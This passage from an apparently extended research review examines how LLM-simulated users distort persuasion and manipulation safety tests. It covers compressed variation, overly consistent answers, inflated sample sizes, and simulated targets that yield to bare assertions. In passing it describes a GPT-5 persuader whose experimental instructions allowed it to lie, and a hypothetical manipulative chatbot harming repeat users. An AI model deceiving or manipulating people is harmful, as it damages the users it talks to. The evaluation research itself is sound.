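One explanation is that the model answers as a typical member of the group instead of as an individual. Suchecki and Florès tested this by estimating the average human answer for each profile. The models' answers correlated more strongly with that average than real people's answers did. The correlation was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, but 0.44 for real people. The models' answers correlated less with those of the specific person behind each persona, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

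Typical answers are only part of the explanation, because both models also exaggerated the differences between profiles. A model that gave exactly the average human answer for each profile would have a total variance of 0.192 in the table above, and so a spread ratio of about 0.44, much lower than either model's ratio.

Any method that makes a best guess for each person loses some variation, whether or not it uses a language model. Park and colleagues trained decision trees, a conventional statistical method, to predict each GSS answer from a person's demographics and other survey answers. The predictions had a spread ratio of 0.85, within the range of 0.83 to 0.87 for simulations built from surveys, interviews or both.

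Personas with little detail reduce variation further, because the model's best guesses about different people are then similar. In the first table, replacing demographics with survey and interview data raised the ratio from 0.70 to 0.87 on survey questions and from 0.26 to 0.55 in the games, which supports this explanation.

Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers. Its spread ratio on the GSS was 0.90 when it was given survey and interview data, but 0.71 when it was given only demographics, almost the same as Opus 5.5's ratio without such training. A model can hardly reproduce differences between people if it has too little information to tell them apart and always gives the most likely answer.

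But a longer persona doesn't always increase variation. Paragraphs that participants wrote about themselves produced less variation on survey questions than five demographic facts did (0.56 against 0.70). The ratio of 0.58 in *Item-Mean Surrogates* comes from Twin-2K-500, a dataset with each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Suchecki and Florès warn that more detail may make simulated answers more predictable without restoring what is individual about them.

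Choosing the simulator with the lowest average error per person can favour one that shows too little variation between people. In the economic games, the Qwen model fine-tuned on surveys and interviews had an average error of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for the Opus 5.5 simulations that used the same data. The Qwen model achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Guessing close to the middle avoids large errors, but it would be a very poor way to estimate how many people react strongly.

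### Instruction tuning

Another possible cause is the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then use instruction tuning to make it follow requests, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. This training may teach the model to prefer one safe answer to questions that different people would answer in many ways.

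*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) provides some evidence that simulated people vary too little. It compares human and model answers to short descriptions of people and situations, sampling 200 answers from a model for each description. Instruction-tuned models' answers had lower standard deviations than human answers. Base models were less stable and gave far more invalid answers.

This is weak evidence about simulated users because it concerns repeated answers to the same description, not differences between personas. Suchecki and Florès likewise consider reinforcement learning from human feedback a plausible cause, since earlier research found that it makes a model's output less diverse. They did not test whether it caused the compression in their data. A direct test would give the same personas to one model before and after instruction tuning, though the base model may not answer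 in a usable form.

Further training on survey data seems to help only partly. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on an earlier round of a survey could rank new questions by how much people would disagree about them, but it still underestimated the amount of disagreement.

### Evidence against compression

Not every chatbot compresses survey answers this much. In Park and colleagues' original analysis with GPT-4o, the spread ratio was 0.94 for demographic simulations and 0.91 for those built from surveys and interviews. GPT-4o and Opus 5.5 are both instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning in general can't explain why Opus 5.5 compresses the demographic simulations and GPT-4o hardly does.

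Some of GPT-4o's variation is probably noise. On a second run, 21% of the GSS answers from its interview simulations changed, compared with about 4% for Opus 5.5. GPT-4o's demographic simulations matched people's answers 56.2% of the time, which is worse than giving everyone the most common answer.

Noise isn't necessarily a problem for a population rate, because the rate depends on how many people are beyond the cutoff, not which people. But an evaluator can't assume that variation in survey answers carries over to reactions. GPT-4o's interview simulations had a spread ratio of 0.93 on the GSS, but they varied too little within each condition of the five experiments.

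The fourth dataset in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, from the American National Election Studies, had a median ratio of 0.99. That result covers only four questions, two of which had ratios below 1.

*Large Language Models respond to Influence like Humans*, an older study by Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, appears to show the opposite of compression. It tested the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, on 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by OpenAI's GPT-3. The overall pattern was the same in both groups, but the study's preprint, *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), reports that the effect was very consistent across statements for people and less so for GPT-3.

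That variation is between messages, whereas compression concerns variation between people. A model could give all its simulated people nearly the same reaction to one statement and a very different reaction to the next, so the finding doesn't count against compression. But if the effect depends heavily on the statement, evaluators have another problem, because a rate measured with a few messages will depend on which ones they chose.

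The effect of repetition also depends on the model. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested it with four newer models and 100 statements. Repetition made Gemma 3 rate statements as more true, as it does with people, while Qwen2.5 raised all its ratings, including how interesting the statements were. GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth and became slightly more sceptical. Llama 3.1 gave slightly higher truth ratings but lower ratings on other qualities. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not change these patterns.

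Adding randomness may not make uniform answers much more varied. When Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the same questions repeatedly, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variance among humans with the same profile.

### How compression changes a rate

As a hypothetical example, suppose people rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot. Among real people, the shifts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 20. Among simulated people, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 8. The simulation doubles the average shift, and its standard deviation is 0.4 times that of real people, within the range that Park and colleagues found in the economic games.

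For a cutoff of c points, a mean shift m and a standard deviation s, the susceptibility rate is

rate = 1 − Φ((c − m)/s)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a certain number of standard deviations from the mean. With a cutoff of 20 points, a real person has to be (20 − 5)/20 = 0.75 standard deviations above the mean to count as persuaded, and 23% are. A simulated person has to be (20 − 10)/8 = 1.25 standard deviations above it, and only 11% are.

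| Cutoff | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 60% | 89% |
| 5 points | 50% | 73% |
| 10 points | 40% | 50% |
| 20 points | 23% | 11% |
| 30 points | 11% | 0.6% |
| 40 points | 4% | about 0.01% |

The two rates are equal where the cutoff is the same number of standard deviations above both means:

(c − 5)/20 = (c − 10)/8, so c ≈ 13.3

At that cutoff, both rates are about 34%. The simulation overstates susceptibility at any lower cutoff and understates it at any higher one. The same simulator could therefore make a chatbot look alarming in a test that counts small changes of opinion and harmless in a test that counts only large ones.

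The simulation can greatly understate how many people change their views by a large amount. Out of a million real users, about 40,000 would shift by at least 40 points, while the simulation would predict only about 90 such users. A shift of that size can take someone from doubting a claim to firmly believing it, so these are presumably the most important cases for a safety test to find.

Correcting the average doesn't solve this, and can make it worse, because the exaggerated average partly offsets the missing variation. If the simulated mean were correct at 5 points and the standard deviation stayed at 8, the rate at a cutoff of 20 points would fall from 11% to 3%, further from the true 23%.

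An evaluator who checks only averages would miss this problem. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated an unpublished 2010 experiment on how people in Korea buy instant noodles. Models that matched the human averages well could still get the distribution wrong. For the number of packs people bought, no model beat a baseline that ignored the experimental conditions and reused the pooled human distribution.

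The crossing point moves when the spread changes. The next table keeps the simulated mean at 10 points and compares the original spread ratio of 0.40 with two ratios that Park and colleagues found on survey questions, 0.70 for demographic prompts and 0.87 for survey and interview prompts.

| Spread ratio | Crossing point | Rate at 5 points | Rate at 20 points | Rate at 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
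| 0.40 | 13 points | 73% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 0.70 | 22 points | 64% | 24% | 1.6% |
| 0.87 | 43 points | 61% | 28% | 4.2% |
| Real people | – | 50% | 23% | 4.0% |

With a spread ratio of 0.87, the simulation overstates susceptibility at almost every cutoff an evaluator would use. It is nearly right at a cutoff of 40 points, but only because the two errors cancel. To know whether a simulated rate is too high or too low, an evaluator would need the mean and standard deviation of real people's shifts, which are usually unavailable.

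Real opinion shifts aren't normally distributed. The scale ends at 0 and 100, and the participants in Moore and colleagues' experiment formed two clusters. The crossing point would therefore be different, but a simulation with too few strong reactions would still understate the rate at high cutoffs.

Compression also distorts yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone pays a con artist. Suppose every user has a 5% chance of paying. A simulator that always gives the most likely response would produce a payment rate of 0%. If the chance were 60%, the simulated rate would be 100%. Simulators are rarely that rigid, but the closer they come to always giving the most likely response, the more they will understate rare harms and overstate common ones.

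## Answers that repeat too consistently

Real people also vary from one day to the next. Someone who turns down a con artist on Monday might pay a similar one on Thursday, when they are tired or distracted. This variation is separate from the differences between people, and a simulation can have too little of either. A thousand simulated users could differ from one another as much as real people do, while each still gives exactly the same answers every time it is asked the same questions.

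Researchers use retest agreement to measure how much a person's answers vary. It is how often a real or simulated person gives the same answer when asked the same question again.

### The same question, asked twice

Park and colleagues had their participants repeat the surveys and games after two weeks. They also reran the interview simulations for 200 of the participants with identical settings. The table shows how often the first and second answers matched.

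| | Simulations, run twice | People, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions | 96% | 80% |
| Personality questions | 92% | 58% |
| Economic games | 89% | 53% |

People changed their survey and personality answers about five times as often as their simulations did, and their choices in the games about four times as often. Adding survey answers to the prompt made almost no difference. In the five experiments, the simulations gave the same answer 78% of the time, but there is no human figure for comparison.

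The table overstates how much steadier the simulations are than people at a single moment, because the people gave their two sets of answers two weeks apart. In that time, a participant may have changed their mind or had a bad day, whereas the second simulation used the same interview transcript as the first and differed only through randomness in the model's output.

The two-week retest probably doesn't overstate people's inconsistency by much on the survey questions, since few of those attitudes should change in two weeks. The questions that people answered less consistently were mostly those that people also answer less reliably in the General Social Survey's repeat surveys, which are two years apart. This suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from questions on which people have no firm view.

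For a safety test, why a person reacts differently from one conversation to the next matters less than the fact that they do, because a chatbot may talk to the same user many times. Suppose 10% of conversations with a manipulative chatbot end in harm. If every user independently has a 10% chance of harm in each conversation, about 88% of users (1 − 0.9²⁰) will have been harmed at least once after 20 conversations. If 10% of users are always harmed and the rest never are, the figure is still 10% after 20 conversations. Real users are somewhere in between, but simulated users who always react the same way are close to the second case. A test that uses them could get the rate for one conversation right and still greatly understate how many people the chatbot eventually harms.

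### Why consistency can look like accuracy

High retest agreement doesn't mean that a simulated person has a stable character. When Park and colleagues ran the model without personas, it still repeated its answers.

Scoring simulations by how often they match a person's answers can also reward repetition. If someone would answer "yes" to a question 90% of the time, a perfect copy of them would too, and the two would match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. A simulation that always says "yes" would match in 90% of cases, so it would score higher even though the copy is more realistic.

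GPT-4o's interview simulations changed their survey answers about as often as people did, but they matched people's answers less often than the steadier Opus 5.5 simulations. This inconsistency may have cost GPT-4o some accuracy. A simulator can reach a human level of inconsistency by adding noise in the wrong places, so retest agreement alone can't show which model is more realistic.

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) is an early report of near-identical answers. The researchers, a different group from Park and colleagues above, repeated published psychology studies with answers from an OpenAI GPT model. They could not analyse six of the studies because nearly all the answers were the same, which they called the "correct answer" effect. Fewer than half of the original findings held up in the eight studies they could analyse.

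### Consistency across questions

Simulated people are also too consistent from one question to another. Real people's views on one issue usually only weakly predict their views on another. Park and colleagues measured this using the average absolute correlation between pairs of GSS questions. The average was 0.12 among real people, 0.36 in simulations built from demographics and 0.21 in those built from surveys and interviews. Fine-tuning a model on other participants' answers lowered it only to 0.19.

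Across all 2,556 pairs of 72 questions, correlations in the interview simulations were twice as strong as among people. The pattern was still mostly right, since questions that were closely related among people were usually closely related in the simulations too.

Politics seems to account for some of the excess. The average correlation between an attitude and a person's ideology was 0.26 among real people, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in the simulations with the most information. The model appears to infer too many of a person's opinions from their politics. Simulated people's behaviour also follows their stated attitudes too closely.

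Part of the excess comes from the lack of variation within each simulated person. When people answer inconsistently, the correlations between their answers get weaker. If two questions are equally reliable, then roughly

observed correlation = underlying correlation × reliability

People's retest correlation on questions with ordered answers was 0.76, while the interview simulations' was about 0.99. Even if the simulations matched people's underlying opinions exactly, the correlations between their answers to different questions would be about 0.99/0.76 = 1.3 times as strong as people's. The actual ratio was 2.0, so the remaining factor of about 1.5 must come from something else, such as the model's reliance on ideology.

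An evaluator who tries several scams on the same personas may therefore find too few who fall for at least one and too many who fall for all of them.

Strong correlations can also hide the compressed variation between people. Evaluators often average several questions into one score, for example for trust. If k questions each have a variance of s² and every pair has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is

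(s²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)r]

With ten questions, this is 0.21s² at the human correlation of 0.12 and 0.42s² at the demographic simulations' 0.36. The stronger correlation makes the standard deviation of the score about 1.43 times as large. But the demographic simulations' answers to each question have only about 0.70 times the human standard deviation, and 0.70 × 1.43 is almost exactly 1. The spread of the total score would look human even though the spread of every answer in it was too small. (This assumes that all ten questions point in the same direction and have average correlations.)

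### Rerunning a persona

Rerunning a persona takes less work than writing a new one, so an evaluator may run 100 personas 50 times each and report a rate from 5,000 conversations. Those conversations contain far less information than conversations with 5,000 different people would.

Let N be the number of personas and m the number of runs of each, so that there are n = N × m conversations. Let σ² be the total variance of the outcomes and ρ the share of it that lies between personas, with the remaining 1 − ρ between runs of the same persona. The variance of the average outcome is then

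(σ²/N) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

More runs shrink only the second term in the brackets. The effective sample size is the number of independent conversations that would give the same variance:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.9, the 5,000 conversations are equivalent to 5,000/(1 + 49 × 0.9) ≈ 111 independent ones. The table shows how little the reruns add, and includes ρ = 0.44, the average correlation between people's first and second choices in the economic games.

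| Runs of each of 100 personas | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.9 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 105 | 139 |
| 10 | 110 | 202 |
| 50 | 111 | 222 |
| Unlimited | 111 | 227 |

A ρ of 0.9 is realistic for simulated answers. For the interview simulations, the correlation between two runs, which estimates ρ, was 0.84 in the economic games and 0.98 for personality scores. In a long conversation, ρ could be lower because the persuader's messages also differ between runs. An evaluator can estimate ρ from the reruns they already have.

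Ignoring ρ makes a result look far more precise than it is. If 40% of the 5,000 conversations end in persuasion, treating the conversations as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. With an effective sample size of 111, the margin is 9.1 points.

GPT-4.5's 57% payment rate in MakeMePay comes from 1,000 conversations that all used the same description of the target. The margin of error of about 3 points applies only to how often GPT-4o pays when given that description. If the correlation between conversations (ρ) is 0.9, the 1,000 conversations are equivalent to sampling roughly one person. Running a million more with the same description would not show how a different kind of target would respond.

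### A narrow interval around the wrong rate

Writing a new persona for every conversation solves the problem of reruns, but it doesn't correct a simulator that is wrong on average. The expected squared error of a simulated rate has two parts:

expected squared error = p(1 − p)/n + (p − q)²

Here p is the rate the simulator would give with unlimited data, q is the true rate among people, and n is the number of independent simulated users. A larger sample shrinks only the first part.

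Suppose the simulator's rate is 40% and the true rate is 25%. The table shows the 95% interval for a sample in which exactly 40% of simulated users are persuaded, along with the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error).

| Simulated users | 95% interval | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% to 61% | 18.6 points |
| 100 | 30% to 50% | 15.8 points |
| 1,000 | 37% to 43% | 15.1 points |
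| 10,000 | 39% to 41% | 15.0 points |

Going from 100 to 10,000 simulated users makes the interval ten times narrower but reduces the typical error by less than one point. Only the interval from 20 users includes the true rate, and it is too wide to be very useful. If every simulated user gives the same answer, the usual formula produces an interval of zero width, however wrong the answer is.

In this example, a random sample of eight or nine real people would typically be about as accurate as the 10,000 simulated users. With a true rate of 25%, a random sample of n people has a typical error of √(0.25 × 0.75/n), which is 15 points when n is about 8.

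*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) estimates this kind of number for actual models. It compares a language model to a call centre staffed by a fixed group of real people, one of whom answers each call. You could learn exactly what that group thinks by calling thousands of times, but the group might still be too small to represent the public.

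To estimate the size of the group, they use questions with known human answers. For each question, they calculate an interval from the first k simulated answers and check whether it contains the human average. They then choose the largest k for which the intervals at k and at every smaller k rarely miss that average. In an illustration with a true rate of 40% and a simulated rate of 60%, the intervals are too wide to be informative up to about 6 answers and exclude the true rate from about 18 onwards.

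An ordinary interval around a biased average misses the true value too often at any sample size. Huang and colleagues therefore widen their interval, which they do in their experiments by doubling the variance in the formula. They then divide the chosen k by the same factor of two to get the number of people the model is equivalent to.

They tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from American surveys and 412 school maths questions. GPT-4o did best on the opinion questions and was worth about 58 people. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, came third, ahead of GPT-5 mini. On the maths questions, where the models predicted how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was worth around 20 people or fewer.

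A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points for a rate near 50%. An evaluator could claim roughly the same precision for GPT-4o's responses to such opinion questions, even after collecting 10,000 responses. The figure describes the model's performance across many questions, so the error on any one question could be larger or smaller.

These numbers also apply only to new questions that resemble the ones used to calculate them. Huang and colleagues did not test persuasion, where simulated people's exaggerated reactions could make a model's answers only as informative as those of even fewer real people. To measure this, an evaluator would need results from a range of similar persuasion experiments on humans.

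## How simulated users behave when someone tries to persuade them

Most of the comparisons so far come from surveys or from one-shot experiments in which simulated people usually overreacted to a message. A conversation gives a simulated user more ways to differ from a real person, who can object, drift back to their old view or lose interest. Two studies from June 2026 compare real and simulated people during the conversation.

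### Belief after every message

In PersuasionTrace, the software that Moore and colleagues built for their experiments, people rate how much they agree with a claim before the conversation, after each message from the persuader, and after the conversation. The persuader was GPT-5, and its instructions allowed it to lie and limited each message to 300 characters.

The 84 people in the two clusters all discussed the claim that social media are making people stupid. The 44 in the first cluster ended about 4 points closer to the persuader's side on average, and the 40 in the second ended about 44 points closer. The second cluster moved a lot early on and then drifted partway back.

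The average shift across all 84 is about 23 points, which fits neither group. A simulator that moved everyone by exactly 23 points would get the average right, but its susceptibility rate would be 100% at a cutoff of 10 points and 0% at a cutoff of 30. If each real person moved about as far as their group's average, the true rate would be 48% at both cutoffs.

The split into two groups is less firm than it sounds, because Moore and colleagues set the clustering algorithm to find two, and it would have found two in almost any data. They also say that the groups differ mainly in how far people moved overall. But the wide range of reactions is real, and a simulated target would have to reproduce it.

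### Yielding to a bare assertion

Moore and colleagues compared three simulated targets. The first is an ordinary language model with a short prompt to reply as the participant and report its current agreement. The second is a language model whose prompt also includes a few related beliefs, such as whether social media feeds shorten attention spans. Both are given the starting level of agreement, but neither has a persona with an age or a background.

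The third target stores its beliefs outside the language model, in a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked probabilities. After each message from the persuader, a language model splits the message into separate arguments and scores them. A formula then updates the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. For an argument on the persuader's side, the formula multiplies the odds of the belief in question by

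1 + (φ/3) × r × u

Here φ is the force of the argument, given which kinds of appeal this target responds to, r is the argument's relevance to the belief, and u is how clearly the argument takes the persuader's side. Both r and u range from 0 to 1. If all three are 0.9, the odds grow by a factor of 1.24, and a belief of 50% rises to 55%. A message with no reasoning, emotion or claim to expertise has a φ near zero, so the belief hardly changes.

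Each target faced GPT-5 and a "naive" persuader, which sent the same sentence every turn, either that the claim was true or that it was false. The comparison covered 27 claims with matched starting beliefs. The middle column of the table shows how much further the target's belief moved, on average and in either direction, with the naive persuader than with GPT-5.

| Simulated target | Extra movement with the naive persuader | Gap between arguing for and against |
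|---|---|---|
| Language model | +7.6 points | 15.4 points |
| Language model with related beliefs | +9.8 points | 23.6 points |
| Belief network | −6.9 points | 7.7 points |

Both ordinary targets therefore moved more in response to a sentence without any argument than to one of the strongest language models of 2025. In the most extreme example Moore and colleagues describe, the claim was that governments should have the right to censor the internet. The plain language model started at 3 out of 100. It was still at 3 after four turns with GPT-5, but rose to 92 after four turns with the naive persuader.

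They don't explain why this happens. Perhaps the model treats a flat statement that the claim is true as information supplied by the test, but treats GPT-5's messages as one side of a debate.

The size of the error is also uncertain, because no human participant faced the naive persuader. Repetition alone can make a statement more believable to people, so the correct human reaction may not be zero. The belief network resists bare assertions partly by design, since its prompt for scoring arguments excludes "mere assertions of opinion without explanation" from reasoning. Its result shows that this design works as intended but doesn't establish that the network matches people.

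Other research suggests that only some models yield without an argument. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested AI agents instead of simulated people and checked whether a change of stance survived eight unrelated interactions. A Llama model's changes lasted most often when the message used no persuasion tactic. With GPT and Mistral models, every tactic made lasting changes more common.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found that assertive wording mattered slightly more to people than to models. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. Replies with more words such as "certainly" were slightly more likely to persuade the real poster, but not clearly more likely to persuade the eight models that played the poster. The replies also contained arguments, so this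 result doesn't contradict the naive persuader's success, but it suggests that confident wording alone isn't what persuades the models.

### Which side wins and which persuader looks best

The last column of the table compares conversations about the same claim in which the persuader argues opposite sides. A target that starts at 1 and hears arguments for the claim should move about as far as one that starts at 99 and hears arguments against it. On the claim that felons should regain the right to vote, the language model with related beliefs went from 1 to 93 in the first case and stayed at 99 in the second.

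On that claim, an evaluator who tested only one side would have found a target that either gives in completely or can't be moved, depending on the side. Earlier research cited by Moore and colleagues found that language models were easier to persuade towards some liberal positions than away from them, which may be what happened here. So a susceptibility rate depends on which claims the evaluator picks and which side the persuader argues.

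Which persuader looks most dangerous also depends on the simulated target. Moore and colleagues ran 405 conversations for each combination of target and persuader, using the naive persuader and five leading models: GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The naive persuader ranked second of the six against the plain language model, first against the language model with related beliefs, and last against the belief network. Gemini was also much less persuasive against the belief network than against the other two targets.

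The simulator's errors affected persuaders differently, so even the comparison between them was unreliable. A developer who used the second target to find the most dangerous persuader would have picked a one-sentence template over five frontier models.

Replacing the ordinary targets with the belief network may not help, because there isn't much evidence that the network behaves like a person. GPT-5.4 rated how human the target seemed in 50 conversations of each kind, on a scale from 0 to 100. The network averaged 81, real people 80, and the two ordinary targets 65 and 64. But these ratings only reflect a language model's judgment of what seems human, and a target could score well by hesitating in the right places even if it ends up with the wrong belief.

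A second test gave each target a real participant's starting beliefs and measured how far its final beliefs were from those of a participant who had started with similar beliefs. On a 0–100 scale, the average error was 14.3 points for the network and 14.5 for both ordinary targets. Moore and colleagues treat this difference of about a quarter of a point, on a single claim, as a pilot result.

Comparing real participants with one another gave a larger error, 15.1 points. A simulator can have a smaller error without being realistic, because guesses near the middle also avoid large errors.

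The human samples are also small, with 32 people in the group that discussed the standard claims and nine in the control group. So there is good reason to distrust the ordinary simulated targets, but the evidence does not yet show that the network is an adequate replacement.

### Customers who lose interest

People who agree to take part in a persuasion experiment normally stay to the end, but customers can leave whenever they like. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses 2,790 real conversations between a language-model sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of these, 793 ended in a verified payment.

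Other researchers had already found that simulated users are too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared them with people in customer service tasks and found that the simulated customers were uniformly polite and less accusatory, which creates an "easy mode" for the system under test. But the people in that research were playing assigned roles. Unlike the parents in Chen's data, someone told to return an item can't decide that they no longer care about it.

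Chen stopped each real conversation at three points, after about 30%, 60% and 90% of the customer's messages. The simulator received everything up to that point, along with the family's profile (such as the child's age, education and income), and wrote the customer's next message. Chen did this because a conversation simulated from the start would soon have differed from the real one, making the two hard to compare.

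A language model then assigned the real message and the simulated one each to one of five stages: resisting, exploring, engaging, considering or deciding. Because both messages follow the same history and the same model labels them, many possible errors cancel out.

Chen numbered the stages from 0 to 4 and subtracted the real customer's stage from the simulated one. The 374 conversations involved 193 buyers and 181 non-buyers. Claude's simulations of the non-buyers were on average 0.40 stages too close to buying, while the average error for the buyers was only 0.09 stages. The table shows how often the main stages occurred.

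| Stage | Real non-buyers | Simulated non-buyers | Real buyers | Simulated buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

One simulated parent asked how much the service cost where the real parent had written "Busy". Another replied "Tell me about it" where the real parent had written "No need".

Simulated buyers were in the considering stage 13 percentage points too often, so the table doesn't quite support Chen's claim that the simulator reproduced the buyers almost exactly. The average error is also small because larger errors cancel. Simulated buyers were 0.20 and 0.28 stages too keen at the first two points, and 0.20 stages too reluctant at the last.

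### More interest but no extra purchases

Suppose an evaluator counts a customer as interested if their message falls in the considering stage. About half of Chen's sample were buyers, compared with 28% of all the conversations. Weighting the percentages in the table to match the real mix gives

real customers: 0.28 × 33.7% + 0.72 × 21.9% ≈ 25%

simulated customers: 0.28 × 46.6% + 0.72 × 40.1% ≈ 42%

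Simulated customers showed interest about two-thirds more often than real ones. But the share of non-buyers' messages in the deciding stage, where a purchase is imminent, was 4.3% for both groups. The simulator turned refusals into questions about the price, but not into commitments to buy. An evaluator who counts friendly replies as successes would therefore be misled far more than one who counts only decisions to pay.

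That doesn't guarantee an accurate payment rate over a whole conversation, because a customer who stays longer gives the agent more chances. If a customer pays with probability a at each turn and leaves with probability b, the share who eventually pay is

a/(a + b)

If real customers have a 2% chance of paying and a 10% chance of leaving at each turn, 17% eventually pay. If simulated customers leave half as often, 29% eventually pay, even though their chance of paying at each turn is still correct. Chen did not run complete simulated conversations, so it isn't known how much this matters in practice.

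Despite the title of his study, Chen also did not measure how often simulated customers leave. Every comparison needs a real message, so a customer who stopped replying contributes nothing after their last one. He measured the reluctance that people express before they leave.

The simulator's error also depended on what the agent had just done. Chen analysed 595 of the messages, including 161 that followed a sales pitch. After a pitch, real customers were in the considering stage 45% of the time and simulated ones 75%. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. When the agent pushed for a sale, real customers resisted in 19% of cases and simulated ones in 11%, though that difference is only just statistically significant.

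A sales agent that pitches constantly would therefore gain more from simulated customers than one that mostly asks questions. Developers who train an agent against such a simulator could end up teaching the agent to be pushy.

### Telling the simulator it may lose interest

The obvious remedy is to tell the simulator that it doesn't have to be interested. Chen tried this on 200 conversations, using a prompt to tell the simulator that real parents aren't always cooperative. Chen allowed the simulated parent to stall, be impatient, change the subject or not answer, and told it not to pretend to be interested just to be polite.

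This worked on average. The error across all conversations went from +0.24 stages to −0.04, and simulated non-buyers resisted almost as often as real ones. But simulated buyers became too reluctant by 0.19 stages, and the gap between the errors for non-buyers and buyers hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. The simulator had become less receptive to the agent in general, including when it played customers who were about to pay.

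Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem. He suspects that instruction tuning causes it by rewarding models for being helpful and engaged, but he did not test this. Even a perfect simulator would fail a test based on the gap, because it sees the conversation so far but not how it ended.

Suppose that after identical conversations, half the customers are about to buy and write stage 3 messages, while the other half are about to give up and write stage 1 messages. A perfect simulator would produce each kind of message half the time, for an average of 2. By Chen's measure, it would be one stage too keen for the non-buyers and one stage too reluctant for the buyers, a gap of 2 even though the simulator made no real error.

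This is probably part of why the gap grew from 0.05 at the first point in the conversation to 0.71 at the last. Real customers' messages reveal more about the outcome as it gets closer.

The average error is a fairer test of a population rate. Weighted to the real share of buyers, it was +0.31 stages with the original prompt and +0.02 with the new one. So the original simulator overstated interest, and the new prompt may have roughly corrected the overall level, although errors in individual stages could still cancel out.

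But the prompt didn't make the simulator better at identifying which customers were losing interest. Chen could tell that the new prompt was about right only because he had the real customers' messages. A milder instruction might have left the simulated customers too keen, and a stronger one could have made them too cold, so without such data an evaluator's choice of wording would in effect determine the rate.

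The study has one author and covers one company, in one language. Parents politely refusing on behalf of an adult child may be less direct than other customers. No human checked the labels, and the labelling model might label messages as resistant merely because they are short, which would affect real customers more than simulated ones. The main result still held when Chen replaced the simulator with a DeepSeek model, and again when a DeepSeek model did the labelling. The conversations are private, so other researchers can't easily relabel them.

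### Errors in both directions

Simulated users can also be too hard to persuade. In the ChangeMyView data, exactly half of the replies had changed the poster's mind, because Chen and colleagues paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one to the same post. They report each model's errors as a share of all its judgments, and the share of replies that a model counted as persuasive follows from these:

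reported rate = 50% − successes it missed + failures it counted as successes

| Who judges the replies | Successes missed | Failures counted as successes | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posters | – | – | 50% |
| GLM-4.7, playing the poster | 30.9% | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, playing the poster | 21.7% | 21.8% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, playing the poster | 8.0% | 37.6% | 79.6% |
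| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as an observer | 38.2% | 8.6% | 20.4% |

Every row uses the same replies, so the persuader's skill can't explain the differences. The rate ranges from 32.5% to 79.6% depending on the model. In the last row, Gemini predicts whether the reply would change the poster's mind instead of playing the poster, and that change alone lowers its rate by 59 points. All eight models had lower rates when predicting than when playing the poster.

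MiniMax gets the rate almost exactly right, but it is wrong about 43.5% of the replies, which is not much better than a coin toss. The rate comes out right because its two kinds of error happen to be the same size and cancel out. They would no longer cancel with a different mix of good and bad arguments.

The models had no information about the poster beyond the post, so personas might have improved their judgments. Some of the "unsuccessful" replies may also have changed the poster's mind later in the discussion, which the data would not show. Neither problem explains why the models disagree so much about the same text.

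Simulated users also respond to different things than people do. Replies that used new vocabulary were more likely to persuade real posters but less likely to persuade the models, which were persuaded more often by replies that stayed close to the original post. A chatbot that offers people a new argument could therefore do worse in a simulated test than one that rephrases what they already said.

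An experiment with a much simpler target shows how large an underestimate can get. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which a persuader reveals facts about three policy proposals to get a target to choose one of them. The first target was a bot with fixed rules that ignored rhetoric, volunteered no information, and switched only if the revealed facts made another proposal better according to its assigned preferences.

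When persuaders had to discover those preferences, human persuaders succeeded against the bot in 29% of games and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, in 6%. When real people with similar assigned preferences played the target instead, human persuaders succeeded in 34% of 44 games and o3 in 51% of 43. With so few games, o3's lead could be chance, but it no longer did worse than the human persuaders.

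The researchers also applied the bot's rules to the conversations with real people. Given the same information, the bot would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of o3's games. People's choices were almost never worse for them than the bot's would have been, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. Some proposals suited both the person and the persuader, and when two options seemed equally good, the bot always kept its first choice, while a person could choose the persuader's proposal.

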